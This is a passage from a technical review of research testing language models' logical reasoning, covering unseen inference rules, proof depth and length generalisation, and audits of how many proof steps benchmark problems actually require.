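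General-purpose models show the same divide between direct answers and written steps. Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on RP and LP problems up to depth 6, without further training. On LP problems of depth 2 or more, direct answers were no better than guessing. Qwen 3 scored over 90% on problems from both samplers when it wrote out its steps.

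## Changing the rules and the shape of the proof

A model that does well on problems from a new sampler may still have been exposed to only a few inference rules and proof lengths. Researchers therefore test it on something that never appeared in its training or in the examples in its prompt. They often call this an "unseen rule", but the term has at least four meanings, and success or failure implies something different for each.

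### What can be new

Imagine a model that has practised on short problems about Alice, each solved with one or two applications of modus ponens.

A test can give the model a new rule, such as "if Alice is smart, then she is left-handed", along with the fact that Alice is smart, and ask whether she is left-handed. If no earlier problem linked "smart" and "left-handed", the model can't get the answer by recalling the rule or associating the words. A model that has learned modus ponens should at least pass this test. Failure would be serious, because modus ponens is supposed to work for any content.

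A test can also combine familiar inference rules in a new way. Suppose some practice problems required only modus ponens, and others required only joining two facts with "and". The new problem requires both. The model is told that Alice is smart, that Alice is cautious, and that if Alice is smart, then she is evil. It must prove that Alice is evil and cautious. A model that succeeds can use the result of one rule as the input to another. If it fails, it may still have learned both rules but apply each only to the kind of problem where it learned that rule.

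Some tests require an inference rule that is missing from the examples. Suppose Alice is kind or smart, she is famous if she is kind, and she is famous if she is smart. Alice must be famous, but modus ponens alone can't prove it, because we don't know which condition holds. The solver has to use proof by cases, assuming first that she is kind and then that she is smart, and showing that she is famous either way. A model that manages this either knew the method already or found another route. Failure is not evidence that a model can't apply modus ponens.

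Lastly, the test can use a bigger proof. Suppose the rules are "if smart, then evil", "if evil, then sad", "if sad, then famous" and "if famous, then kind". Getting from "Alice is smart" to "Alice is kind" takes four steps, which makes this proof deeper than any in the model's training data. A rule such as "if smart, cautious, evil and sad, then famous" makes a proof wider, because one step depends on four conditions. Success suggests that the model can repeat or extend what it learned. Failure is ambiguous, because a model can have the right rule and still make mistakes in handling the extra steps or conditions.

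### Six inference rules in 2023

*Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models* (Saparov, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tests new combinations, missing inference rules and bigger proofs with one problem generator, PrOntoQA-OOD. OOD stands for "out of demonstration", meaning that the solved examples in the prompt differ in kind from the test problem. The six inference rules are almost a complete set for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if-then". The categories have invented names, as in PrOntoQA, but the table uses real words for clarity. Its last column shows how the models did when no example in the prompt was devoted to the rule.

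| Inference rule | Example | Used without its own examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Alex is a cat, and all cats are carnivores, so Alex is a carnivore. | Partly |
| Conjunction introduction | Alex is a cat. Alex is orange. So Alex is a cat and orange. | Yes |
| Conjunction elimination | Alex is a cat and orange, so Alex is orange. | Yes |
| Disjunction introduction | Alex is a cat, so Alex is a cat or orange. | Yes |
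| Proof by cases | Alex is a cat or a dog. Both are warm-blooded, so Alex is warm-blooded. | No |
| Proof by contradiction | Alex is cold-blooded. If Alex were a mammal, he would not be. So he is not a mammal. | Only by GPT-3.5, with a different rule |

The models had to write a full proof, which a program translated into logic and checked, as with PrOntoQA. A lucky guess could not pass, because the proof needed an unbroken path of correct steps to the goal.

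Saparov and colleagues tested four models, all now outdated: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion, and FLAN-T5 with 11 billion. They ran 100 trials per experiment and plotted the accuracies. With so few trials, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, so only large differences are informative.

Each prompt in the rule tests had eight solved examples. When the examples used the same rule as the test problem, most models did reasonably well, and GPT-3.5 did best. FLAN-T5 could handle only modus ponens and conjunction elimination. LLaMA did about as well as PaLM, though PaLM is much larger.

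For the harder test, the researchers drew the eight examples at random from the other five rules. No model could then do proof by cases. In one problem, GPT-3.5 was told that Max is a tumpus, a rompus or a lempus, and that each of these is a gorpus. It wrote "Max is a tumpus" as if this were a fact, followed a useless line of reasoning, and finally asserted the correct conclusion, that Max is a gorpus, without a correct proof.

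GPT-3.5 solved problems designed for proof by contradiction, but it used modus tollens instead, which derives "not A" directly from "if A, then B" and "not B". This is valid, and the scoring accepted it. So a problem designed around one inference rule may not require that rule.

The successes are less impressive than the table suggests, because the examples for one rule often contain others. According to the paper's description of its generator, the examples for the other five rules all use modus ponens too. Examples of proof by contradiction also use conjunction introduction and disjunction introduction. When the researchers left out the dedicated examples for either introduction rule, the chance that at least one of the eight examples was a proof by contradiction was 1 − (4/5)⁸, or about 83%. Of the four rules that models could use without dedicated examples, only conjunction elimination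 seems to have been absent from the prompts.

Saparov and colleagues conclude that pretraining had not taught the models to build a proof on a temporary assumption ("suppose Alex is a cat"). But most of the models could do this after a few examples, which seem more likely to have brought out an existing ability than to have taught a new one. A model shown eight direct proofs may also imitate their format and never write "suppose". The failure therefore shows only that these models didn't use the rule without being shown examples of it, not that they lacked it.

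### Mixed, deeper and wider proofs

To test new combinations, Saparov and colleagues generated proofs that used two, three or four of the inference rules. One set of prompts contained mixed proofs like the test problem, and another demonstrated each rule separately. Accuracy was about the same with both sets in all but three of the 16 comparisons, and PaLM, LLaMA and FLAN-T5 sometimes did better with the separate examples. The models could evidently combine the rules themselves, although GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trouble with four. However, similar accuracy with both sets shows this ability only when accuracy is high, since a model that fails with both would also score about the same on each.

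In the depth tests, the example proofs had two steps and the test proofs had up to five. Accuracy fell as the proofs got deeper, and usually did so even when the examples were as deep as the test problem. Most of the drop therefore came from deeper proofs being harder, although the paper's abstract describes it as difficulty generalising to longer proofs. Results for width depended on the rule. Models were good at taking one item out of a longer "and" list, but only GPT-3.5 could build longer lists than it had seen.

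### Distractors that force a choice

If a problem contains only one sentence beginning "All cats are…", a model can apply it without checking whether it helps prove the conclusion. PrOntoQA-OOD removes this shortcut by adding a distractor for each step of the proof, whereas the original PrOntoQA had one per problem. Alongside the useful rule "all cats are feline", the generator might add "all cats are graceful", which is equally applicable but doesn't help prove the conclusion. It also adds an irrelevant fact about the individual and a rule that applies to that fact.

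Other inference rules need more elaborate distractors. If the proof uses "everything that is a cat and orange is friendly", a distractor might begin "everything that is a cat and old", and the problem also includes the fact that Alex is old, so that both rules apply. In proofs by cases, an extra rule leads from each alternative to a useless conclusion, and another leads from an irrelevant category to the real conclusion. The conclusions of these extra rules can't contradict the rest of the problem.

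The researchers then removed the distractors from the solved examples but left them in the test problems. Most results barely changed. GPT-3.5 did worse on modus ponens and proof by cases, and in one failed proof it copied a string of irrelevant premises before reaching the goal. It had probably learned from the examples that every premise belongs in the proof. But the examples without distractors also listed premises in a fixed order, while the test problems were shuffled, so the distractors may not be the only cause.

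### A held-out pair of operations

Any ordinary inference rule may have appeared in a language model's pretraining data. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* avoids this problem by training small networks from scratch. Its tasks use binary numbers and rows of cells rather than deduction in natural language, but they give unusually good control over what is new to the network.

One task uses seven operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63, written in binary. XOR, for example, gives a 1 wherever two numbers have different digits, and OR gives a 1 wherever at least one of them has a 1. The network receives five numbers, such as 13, 7, 3, 11 and 4. It must find which two operations turn the first three numbers into the fourth, then apply them again with the fifth number in place of the third. Here 13 XOR 7 is 10, and 10 OR 3 is 11, so the network should write 13 XOR 7 = 10 and 10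 OR 4 = 14, and name the operations.

Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs. Each network was trained on 48 of them, with about 3,000 examples per pair, and tested on the remaining one. The held-out pair was therefore a new combination of operations that had all appeared in training. The experiment held out each of the 49 pairs in turn, with three networks for each. Average accuracy on the held-out pair was 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. The table shows the four pairs that the paper studies most closely.

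| Held-out pair | Full working | Operations named with arbitrary letters | No intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3% | 65.9% | 14.5% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 56.3% | 33.3% |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2% | 24.6% | 6.1% |

Three methods that predict from similar training examples did far worse than the networks. Two scored 0% on every pair, and the best averaged 4.3%. So the networks had learned something about the separate operations that they could recombine. But the training data contained almost everything needed, and the networks used only part of it. A simple program that worked out a table for each operation from the same training chains, then tried every pair, scored over 99% on the pairs reported.

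Right shift moves all the binary digits one place to the right and drops the last one, so 12 and 13 both become 6. Because different inputs can give the same result, a network can fit the training chains with an approximate version of the operation, a shortcut that fails when the new pair requires the exact one. Pairs of similar operations, such as OR and AND, were harder still, because the chains contained less evidence for telling them apart. The networks did well on the familiar chains whichever pair was missing, so ordinary test accuracy did not reveal these failures.

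The paper's other experiment supports a stronger claim. It uses a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and training never gave the network the correct output for one of them. If the missing pattern is 110, the correct output is 0. Changing any single digit gives 010, 100 or 111, which all have the output 1, so copying the most similar examples gives the wrong answer. The paper proves that several standard methods based on similarity must fail here.

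Two-layer Transformers recovered the missing output in 47 of 60 longer training runs. They could do so because they had to predict several steps ahead, and a wrong guess for the hidden pattern caused errors in later cells whose values were given in training. The training data therefore determined the hidden output without including it. This is good evidence that Transformers can do more than compare new cases with old ones, but it doesn't show that they can learn an inference rule for which their training data contains no evidence.

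*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested new combinations of relations separately from new relations, using questions about invented people, such as the occupation of someone's business partner. A small language model trained directly on these questions scored 90.3% on familiar sequences of relations, 76.3% on new sequences of familiar relations, and 18.4% when a question included a relation that no training question had used. Some of the facts had to come from the model's memory, so part of this last drop may reflect trouble retrieving facts rather than combining them.

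### Longer chains and shorter chains

If a model can prove that all a are d from "all a are b", "all b are c" and "all c are d", it should also be able to prove that all a are c from the first two premises. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, tested this as well as the more usual direction. They call it recursive generalisation when a model goes from shorter chains to longer ones, and compositional generalisation when it goes from longer chains to shorter ones. (Saparov and colleagues use "compositional" for proofs that mix inference rules.)

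The problems are syllogisms extended to many premises, with made-up words. Each collection of about 40 premises supports over 1,300 conclusions, which fall into seven types. The researchers fine-tuned a small T5 and GPT-4o-mini on two tasks. One is to select exactly the premises needed for a conclusion. The other is to supply the statement that produces a contradiction if the conclusion is false. The researchers trained some versions on every chain length and others without the five shortest or the five longest of each type. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

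| Task and model | Short chains, trained on all lengths | Short chains, trained without them | Long chains, trained on all lengths | Long chains, trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting premises, T5 | 99 | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| Selecting premises, GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 76 | 83 | 82 |
| Contradiction, T5 | 99 | 67 | 76 | 71 |
| Contradiction, GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 85 | 88 | 86 |

Leaving the long chains out of training lowered scores on them by at most five points, because these chains were hard even for models trained on them. Leaving out the short chains lowered scores on them by between 13 and 32 points, although they were almost trivial for models trained on all lengths. Without the columns for models trained on all lengths, we might conclude that the models generalised equally badly in both directions.

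Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the models lack true compositionality. But part of the drop can be explained by strict scoring. The first task counts an answer as wrong if it includes any unnecessary premise, even when the proof still works. Accepting such answers would raise GPT-4o-mini's score from 76% to about 85%. These answers contained about five unnecessary premises on average, so the model may have learned that answers should be long.

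The results also varied widely across the seven types, which an average would hide. When the conclusion simply joined the ends of a chain, T5 scored 99% on the short lengths missing from its training. It scored only 35% on those lengths for another type, in which "all a are b", "all c are d" and "some a are not d" together prove that some b are not c. When its training included all lengths, it scored 96% on short problems of this type.

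### Depth and richer logic under reinforcement learning

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* introduces ScaleLogic, a generator that varies proof depth and the richness of the logic separately. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning and received a reward only if its final answer was correct.

Each problem offers four candidate conclusions, only one of which follows from the premises. The generator builds a separate proof for each candidate, working backwards from the conclusion. It then breaks three of the proofs, each by deleting one premise or, if the logic includes "not", sometimes by reversing part of one. The wrong candidates look much like the right one, so the model has to find the missing step.

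The table shows how much γ, the exponent relating training steps to proof depth (T ∝ D^γ), rises as the logic gets richer, and how much doubling the depth multiplies the training steps required.

| Logic | γ | Training needed for twice the depth |
|---|---|---|
| If-then only | 1.05 | 2.1 times as much |
| Adding "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Adding "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Adding "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
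| Adding "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

The model reached 90% accuracy on problems up to depth 96 after 80 training steps with if-then rules alone, but needed 98 steps for depth 8 with the full logic. Some of the "or" problems require proof by cases, which all four models of 2023 had failed at unless they saw examples of it.

The researchers took several precautions against shortcuts. Every problem uses new random five-letter words for its properties, and the premises and candidates appear in random order. The generator randomly picks which premise to break, so its position is not a clue. Up to five distractor rules can connect to the real proofs on one side only, so they never create a new proof. A theorem prover checked 1,000 problems from each configuration and found no wrong labels.

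One small clue remains. In the if-then version, a proof of depth D consists of D rules and one fact. If the deleted premise is the last rule, the original proof no longer has a rule leading to the candidate, and a solver could often reject the candidate immediately. This happens to one in D + 1 wrong candidates, or about 8% at depth 12, so the clue can't explain high accuracy on deep problems.

Richer logic also makes the text longer and adds words such as "and" and "or". To check whether this caused the extra difficulty, the researchers padded the if-then rules with phrases that don't change their meaning, as in "If Alice is abcde and True, then Alice is bcdef or False". The exponent γ stayed about the same (0.98 compared with 1.06), so the logic made training slower, not the wording.

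They also checked the model's written reasoning. In 1,768 correct answers from a model trained on the full logic, 94.6% of the statements it asserted followed from the premises. In 89.4% of these answers, the earlier statements were enough to establish the conclusion. Some of the rest may be valid arguments by elimination, which the check did not count. The model had mostly learned to produce sound derivations, even though it was rewarded only for its final answer.

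But models trained on problems up to depth 12 or 14 stayed accurate only somewhat beyond that, and fell to about the level of guessing at three times the training depth. Six leading general-purpose models, tested without this training, also did much worse on deep problems.

### A missing rule or too little computation

A model that fails on proofs three times as deep as those it was trained on may not have learned a general rule. It may instead have learned the rule but be unable to apply it that many times, for example because it has too few layers, too little room to write out its steps, or too high an error rate per step.

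*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* examines the role of layers in a task much like following if-then rules. The input lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, and the model must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, the paper proves that no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this in one step for chains of every length. A single layer is enough if the model writes down each point as it goes. Larger networks can still answer directly at depths well beyond those in SimpleLogic.

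Written steps remove this obstacle only if the model has room for enough of them. For its deepest tests, ScaleLogic raised the limit on answer length from about 8,000 to 33,000 tokens (words or parts of words) so that cut-off answers wouldn't be mistaken for reasoning failures. The decline at three times the training depth therefore has a cause other than cut-off answers.

Small errors at each step could be enough to explain lower accuracy on longer proofs. If a model applies a rule correctly 98% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it completes 90% of five-step proofs, 67% of twenty-step proofs and 36% of fifty-step proofs. In general, its accuracy is pᴰ, where p is its reliability at each step and D is the number of steps. We would expect this pattern of decline from a model that has the right rule but applies it imperfectly. A sudden collapse just beyond the training depth would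 be harder to explain this way.

The training data also affect whether a model learns a procedure that extends to longer problems. *Outcome-Based RL* proves this for a simplified one-layer Transformer that already slightly prefers moving forwards along a chain. If enough training problems start near the end of the chain, the model learns to take the correct next step with probability arbitrarily close to 1, on chains of any difficulty the task allows. If every problem starts far from the end, it learns almost nothing, even if training time grows exponentially with the chain's length. From that far away, a model that still jumps between the two chains finishes on the right one about half the time, and small improvements in its steps barely change this, so the final reward gives it almost nothing to learn from.

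Experiments with language models on systems of arithmetic equations show a similar effect. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different mixtures and tested it on problems of difficulty 15, where difficulty measures how much reasoning a problem requires. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy, while a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture from 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%, although the model had never trained on anything as hard as the test. Training on very easy problems alone did not work. ScaleLogic's results agree: γ was 2.36 when the model trained only on the deepest problems, 1.70 with an even mixture of depths, and 1.33 when the depth increased gradually. (All three figures are for the logic with "if-then" and "and".)

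A failure on longer proofs is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a rule, unless the researchers have ruled out these other causes. They can let the model write out its steps, give it enough room, check which steps go wrong, and compare it with a model trained on proofs of the same length. Limited computation is a much less plausible explanation for failures on short proofs. The 2023 models failed at proof by cases on problems of depth 1, and T5's score fell from 96% to 35% on syllogisms shorter than those it had trained on.

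## Whether a problem requires the steps it claims

Many depth tests take the length of a proof from the program that generated the problem. The program makes up a proof with, say, five steps, writes down its starting statements as premises, adds distractors and labels the problem "depth 5". Five steps are enough to solve the problem, but they may not be necessary. If a model can take a shorter route, its success is weak evidence that it can handle five-step proofs.

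Juran and colleagues calculated what the problems in several well-known tests require. ProofWriter questions of depth 5 require nearly all five steps, while FLD×2 problems of the same nominal depth have only about two steps that no proof can avoid.

### A five-step chain with 42 proofs

The main example has one fact, A, and five rules: A gives B, B gives C, C gives D, D gives E, and E gives F. The query is F. If modus ponens is the only inference rule, there is exactly one proof. It derives B, C, D, E and F in turn, and F is unreachable if any of these five steps is missing.

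A solver that can also use hypothetical syllogism, which turns "A gives B" and "B gives C" into "A gives C", can combine rules before applying them to any fact. For instance, it can merge all five rules into "A gives F" in four steps, then apply modus ponens once. This proof also has five steps, but it shares none of them with the first proof and never establishes B, C, D or E.

The solver can combine any two neighbouring premises and repeat this until only F is left. The number of proofs is the number of ways to bracket six items in pairs, which is 42. A chain of two rules has 2 proofs, a chain of three has 5, and a chain of four has 14. All 42 proofs have five steps and use all six premises, but no particular step is required.

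Chaining also makes the proof shallower. The solver can derive B, "B gives D" and "D gives F" separately, then combine the first two to get D, and finally combine D with "D gives F" to get F. That takes three levels instead of five. A chain of six rules also fits into three levels, which matches Vompa and Tammet's finding that about three layers were enough for six steps when each rule had one condition. Chaining doesn't help a model that writes out one step at a time, because the total number of steps stays the same.

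A single "depth" label therefore mixes up several quantities:

- A mandatory step is an inference step that occurs in every proof of the answer.
- The shallowest proof is the one with the fewest levels.
- The smallest proof is the one with the fewest steps in total.
- A minimal proof is one that stops working if any of its steps is removed.

A program can find the mandatory steps from any one proof, since that proof must contain all of them. It bans each step of the proof in turn, and a step is mandatory if the query cannot be proved without it.

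A problem can be long and still have no mandatory step, for example if it has two separate ten-step proofs. Juran and colleagues call a problem re-routed if it has no mandatory step but has several proofs of two or more steps, all from the same premises. The five-step chain is re-routed once the solver can chain rules. A problem is over-determined if different sets of premises lead to the answer. Suppose Alice is smart and cautious. If she is smart, she is evil, and if she is evil, she is famous. If she is cautious, she is sad, and if she is sad, she is famous. The solver can prove that Alice is famous either from her being smart or from her being cautious, whichever inference rules it uses. The other problems without a mandatory step are very short. Either the query is already a premise, or a single step is enough and several inference rules can supply it.

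### Why depth depends on the inference rules

"From A and the five rules, conclude F" is a valid inference rule, and a solver that had it would need only one step. Textbooks wouldn't list that rule, but less extreme shortcuts are common. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) introduced FLD×2, which includes compound rules such as syllogism because language models had trouble building long proofs from basic steps alone.

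Juran and colleagues prove that giving a solver more inference rules can never make an avoidable step mandatory, though it can make a mandatory step avoidable. They call this result monotonicity. Every old proof still works, so a step that some proof avoids stays avoidable. For the same reason, the minimum proof depth and size can decrease but not increase.

A step that is avoidable under one set of rules remains avoidable when more rules are added, so a claim that a step is mandatory holds only for the rules it was calculated with. Juran and colleagues checked how much this matters by adding rules that do two steps at once. The average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7, but the problems stayed in roughly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). Nobody knows exactly which rules a trained network uses, so these counts describe the problem, not how the model solves it.

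### What the audit found

The table shows averages per problem. In Blocksworld, a planning test, the steps are actions and the smallest proof is the shortest plan.

| Test | Claimed steps | Levels in shallowest proof | Steps in smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
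| FLD×2, all depths | 2.0 | 1.43 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 40% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | none | 2.79 | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Blocksworld | none | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 0% |

ProofWriter does well, although Tafjord and colleagues noted that some of its depth-5 questions have over 3,000 proofs. But in the comparison with FLD×2, the gap between 4.74 and 2.08 partly reflects a difference in inference rules. Juran and colleagues turned ProofWriter's problems into programs whose only kind of step is applying a stated rule to statements already proved. If a solver could also chain the rules, many of ProofWriter's steps would presumably become avoidable, as in the five-step chain. The audit of FLD×2 does allow chaining, which is fair because FLD×2's own reference proofs use it.

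FLD×2 counts going from a statement about everything to one about a named individual as a step, but the audit does not. Without those steps, the claimed length at depth 5 is 4.35. About half of these problems also have a real shortcut. The audit could not include 35% of the depth-5 problems, mostly because their proofs need temporary assumptions or "there is" statements, and the excluded problems may be harder than the rest. Across all depths, 40% of FLD×2 problems have no mandatory step, but this overstates the shortfall because 59 of the 400 problems in that sample were look-up questions that claim no steps. Still, as the claimed depth rises from 1 to 5, the number of mandatory steps rises only from 0.84 to 2.08.

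*ZebraLogic* (2025) is a set of 1,000 grid puzzles like the Zebra puzzle. Models' accuracy drops sharply as the puzzles get more complex. Solving a whole grid requires every clue, but most individual cells can be solved without any particular intermediate step, usually because a solver can reach them in a single step or combine the same clues in different orders. A model can therefore fill in a cell correctly while ignoring most of the puzzle, so accuracy on complete grids is better evidence of long reasoning than accuracy on cells.

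Some test problems can be solved in fewer steps than they appear to require. ProverQA supplies a chain of reasoning with each problem, and a theorem prover has verified the answers. But in 54% of its hard problems and 8% of its easy ones, fewer premises than the chain uses are enough to prove the answer. The Boxes test describes objects being put into, taken out of and moved between seven boxes, then asks what a box contains. In its basic version, the last sentence that mentions an object always shows where it is, however long the story, so a model could answer every question correctly without tracking the earlier moves.

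*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" appears to need four layers of reasoning. But if all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event settles the answer. Only 3 of the 120 four-layer questions in an existing test, Hi-ToM, needed a different event for each layer. The paper also tested new questions that all met this requirement. When answering directly, GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% of the one-layer questions and 32.5% of the four-layer questions right. People got only 6.7% of the four-layer questions right, but they could not reread the stories.

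### Mystery Blocksworld: the same steps in other words

Two problems can require the same steps and still differ greatly in difficulty. In Blocksworld, a solver rearranges stacked blocks one at a time by picking them up, putting them down, stacking and unstacking them. Mystery Blocksworld gives these actions unrelated names, so that "pick up" becomes "attack", and a block "craves" another instead of being on top of it. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions have the same plan lengths, mandatory actions and number of plans.

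*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that earlier language models solved up to 62.6% of Blocksworld problems but under 5% of the Mystery ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones and 37.3% of a version with random strings as names. *PlanBench* (2022), the source of the ordinary and Mystery versions, attributes GPT-4's success on ordinary Blocksworld to pattern matching, because GPT-4 solved only 4.3% of the Mystery problems. The wording certainly causes the drop, but new names can introduce misleading associations as well as remove helpful ones.

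Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* with 15 sets of replacement names. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, solved 96% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, but between 5% and 47% with the new names, depending on the words. It did worst with words that are related in some other way, such as "plant" and "harvest". With random strings, it identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the original names, so it had probably seen a similar version in training.

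The number of unfamiliar names matters too. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the actions and relations in the same 40 problems. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 27 with the original names, 19 with half the names replaced and 16 with all replaced. It never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan. Some of these failures may be copying errors, since any action name not on the new list counted as a mistake.

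The latest models depend much less on familiar names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new planning tasks of eight types, some far longer than those in PlanBench. When they replaced every name with a random string, the number of tasks GPT-5 solved fell from 205 to 152, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only from 245 to 231. Gemini's written reasoning often identified four of the eight types, including Blocksworld, without their names. But it solved seven fewer tasks among those four types and seven fewer among the other four, so recognition can't explain its strong results. Its reasoning was also much longer for the renamed tasks, which suggests that they still took more effort to solve.

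### What makes FLD×2 problems hard

Juran and colleagues gave 763 FLD×2 problems to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The correct label was always True or False, never Unknown. DeepSeek got 90.5% of its readable answers right, and gpt-oss got 67.0%. Nearly all the wrong answers were Unknown, so the models had failed to find a proof rather than found a wrong one.

Errors increased with the claimed length of the proof, but longer proofs also more often needed a general statement, one about everything of a certain kind. gpt-oss solved 77.4% of the problems that didn't need such a statement, but only 44.4% of those that did. Even among problems with the same claimed length, its accuracy was 20 to 40 points lower when a general statement was needed.

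The wording may be part of the cause. FLD×2 often expresses general statements with "some" or "something", as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed". In their replies, the models treated such sentences as being about one particular thing, which is a defensible reading of strange English. The researchers therefore changed only the quantifier in 161 problems with general statements, for example from "something that" to "everything that".

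This raised gpt-oss's accuracy from 59% to 66% and DeepSeek's from 58% to 63%. The 95% intervals for the gains run from 0 to 13 points for gpt-oss and from −1 to 11 points for DeepSeek, so both effects are borderline. Scores on the unchanged problems had varied by about as much between runs, so the researchers compared only answers from the same day. Even if the gains are real, both models got more than a third of the reworded problems wrong.

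The depth measures helped predict errors even after the researchers accounted for general statements, so length was still relevant. Among problems with the same claimed length and smallest proof size, gpt-oss did better when more of the steps were mandatory, so alternative routes did not make the problems easier for it. This may be because a solver with several partial routes open has more ways to go wrong. The share of mandatory steps had no such effect on DeepSeek.

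### Problems that cannot be shortened

To measure the effect of length alone, Juran and colleagues needed problems that require every planned step. Their program works backwards from the query and avoids combinations of steps known to have a shortcut. It then checks the finished problem, and a separate program can verify the result. Generating ordinary problems and filtering them would mean discarding 95% of those with 30 planned steps in propositional logic, because only 5% need every step.

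One of these problems asks whether Kenji is calm. The premises are that Jonas studies law, that Grace is not busy, and that either Nora is happy or Kenji is calm. In addition, if Tara drinks tea, then Grace is busy. The last premise is that if Jonas studies law, then if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired. Because Grace is not busy, the solver can infer that Tara does not drink tea. Because Jonas studies law, the solver can also infer that if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired. Together, these two results show that Nora is not happy and Bob is tired. It follows that Nora is not happy, and therefore that Kenji is calm. This proof takes five steps and is the only minimal proof under the rules allowed.

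The researchers then tested language models on 600 new problems with 1 to 20 mandatory steps, worded with "every", "all" or "no". The table shows percentage accuracy on the problems labelled True or False.

| Model | 1–3 steps (29 problems) | 4–7 steps (73) | 8–12 steps (139) | 13 or more steps (166) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 95 |
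| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 89 | 40 | 13 | 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 90 | 45 | 22 | 13 |

DeepSeek's perfect score shows the problems are solvable as written. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, gpt-oss's accuracy still fell from 58% on those with up to seven steps to 17% on those with 13 or more, so longer texts alone don't explain its decline.

The decline is also steeper than small, independent errors at each step would suggest. If gpt-oss solved two-step problems 89% of the time and was equally reliable at every step, it would solve about 56% of ten-step problems, but it solved only 13% of problems with 8 to 12 steps. The replies are more informative than this rough estimate, which rests on only 29 short problems. Again gpt-oss mostly answered Unknown, claiming that a premise was missing, but the premise was in the text in every error that the researchers traced by hand.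 It apparently had trouble finding the next premise rather than applying an inference rule.

When the inference rules allow chaining, a chain of modus ponens steps always has a shortcut, so the program that generates these problems never builds such a chain. Problems with many required steps can therefore differ from older tests in form as well as in guaranteed length.

### Do more mandatory steps make better training data?

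The researchers next fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on two sets of 3,000 problems. The planted proofs averaged 5.8 steps in both sets, and the texts were about equally long. In the first set, nearly all the steps were mandatory (also 5.8 on average), while in the second only 2.5 were. If mandatory steps teach a model to reason, training on the first set should work better.

Training on more mandatory steps at first seemed to help. The researchers measured how often each model preferred the correct answer between True and False. This score rose by 11 points on QMLTP, a collection of problems in modal logic (the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly"), and by 3 points on FLD×2.

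Most of this gain came from a shortcut. In the set with more mandatory steps, queries labelled False contained a negation 34 percentage points more often than queries labelled True, compared with 13 points in the other set. A model could therefore learn to answer False whenever it saw a "not". This rule alone scores 77.3% on QMLTP. The model trained on more mandatory steps did 19 points better than the other model on QMLTP problems where the rule gives the right answer, but 15 points worse where it gives the wrong one.

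The researchers then rebuilt both sets so that half the queries with each label contained a negation. Over 14 training runs, they found no clear difference between the two sets on any of eight tests. The largest gap was 5 points on QMLTP, with an interval from about 0 to 10. Problems with more mandatory steps did not improve reasoning, at least in a small model trained only to predict labels.

The mix of lengths mattered more. When the researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B only on problems with eight or more mandatory steps, it answered Unknown to 53% of FLD×2 problems that had a proof. When it did answer True or False, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 64% for a model trained on an equal mix of short, medium and long problems. Training only on long problems therefore made the model answer Unknown too often without making it worse at telling True from False. Including some short problems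 prevented the excess Unknown answers.

None of the training mixtures fixed a more basic fault, which is that the models often answered True even when a mandatory premise was missing. The researchers tested groups of three problems: one with a provable query (True), one with a mandatory premise removed (Unknown) and one with the query negated (False). Because of this fault, even models trained on the best mixture got all three right in only 34% of the groups.

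### Reading a drop in accuracy

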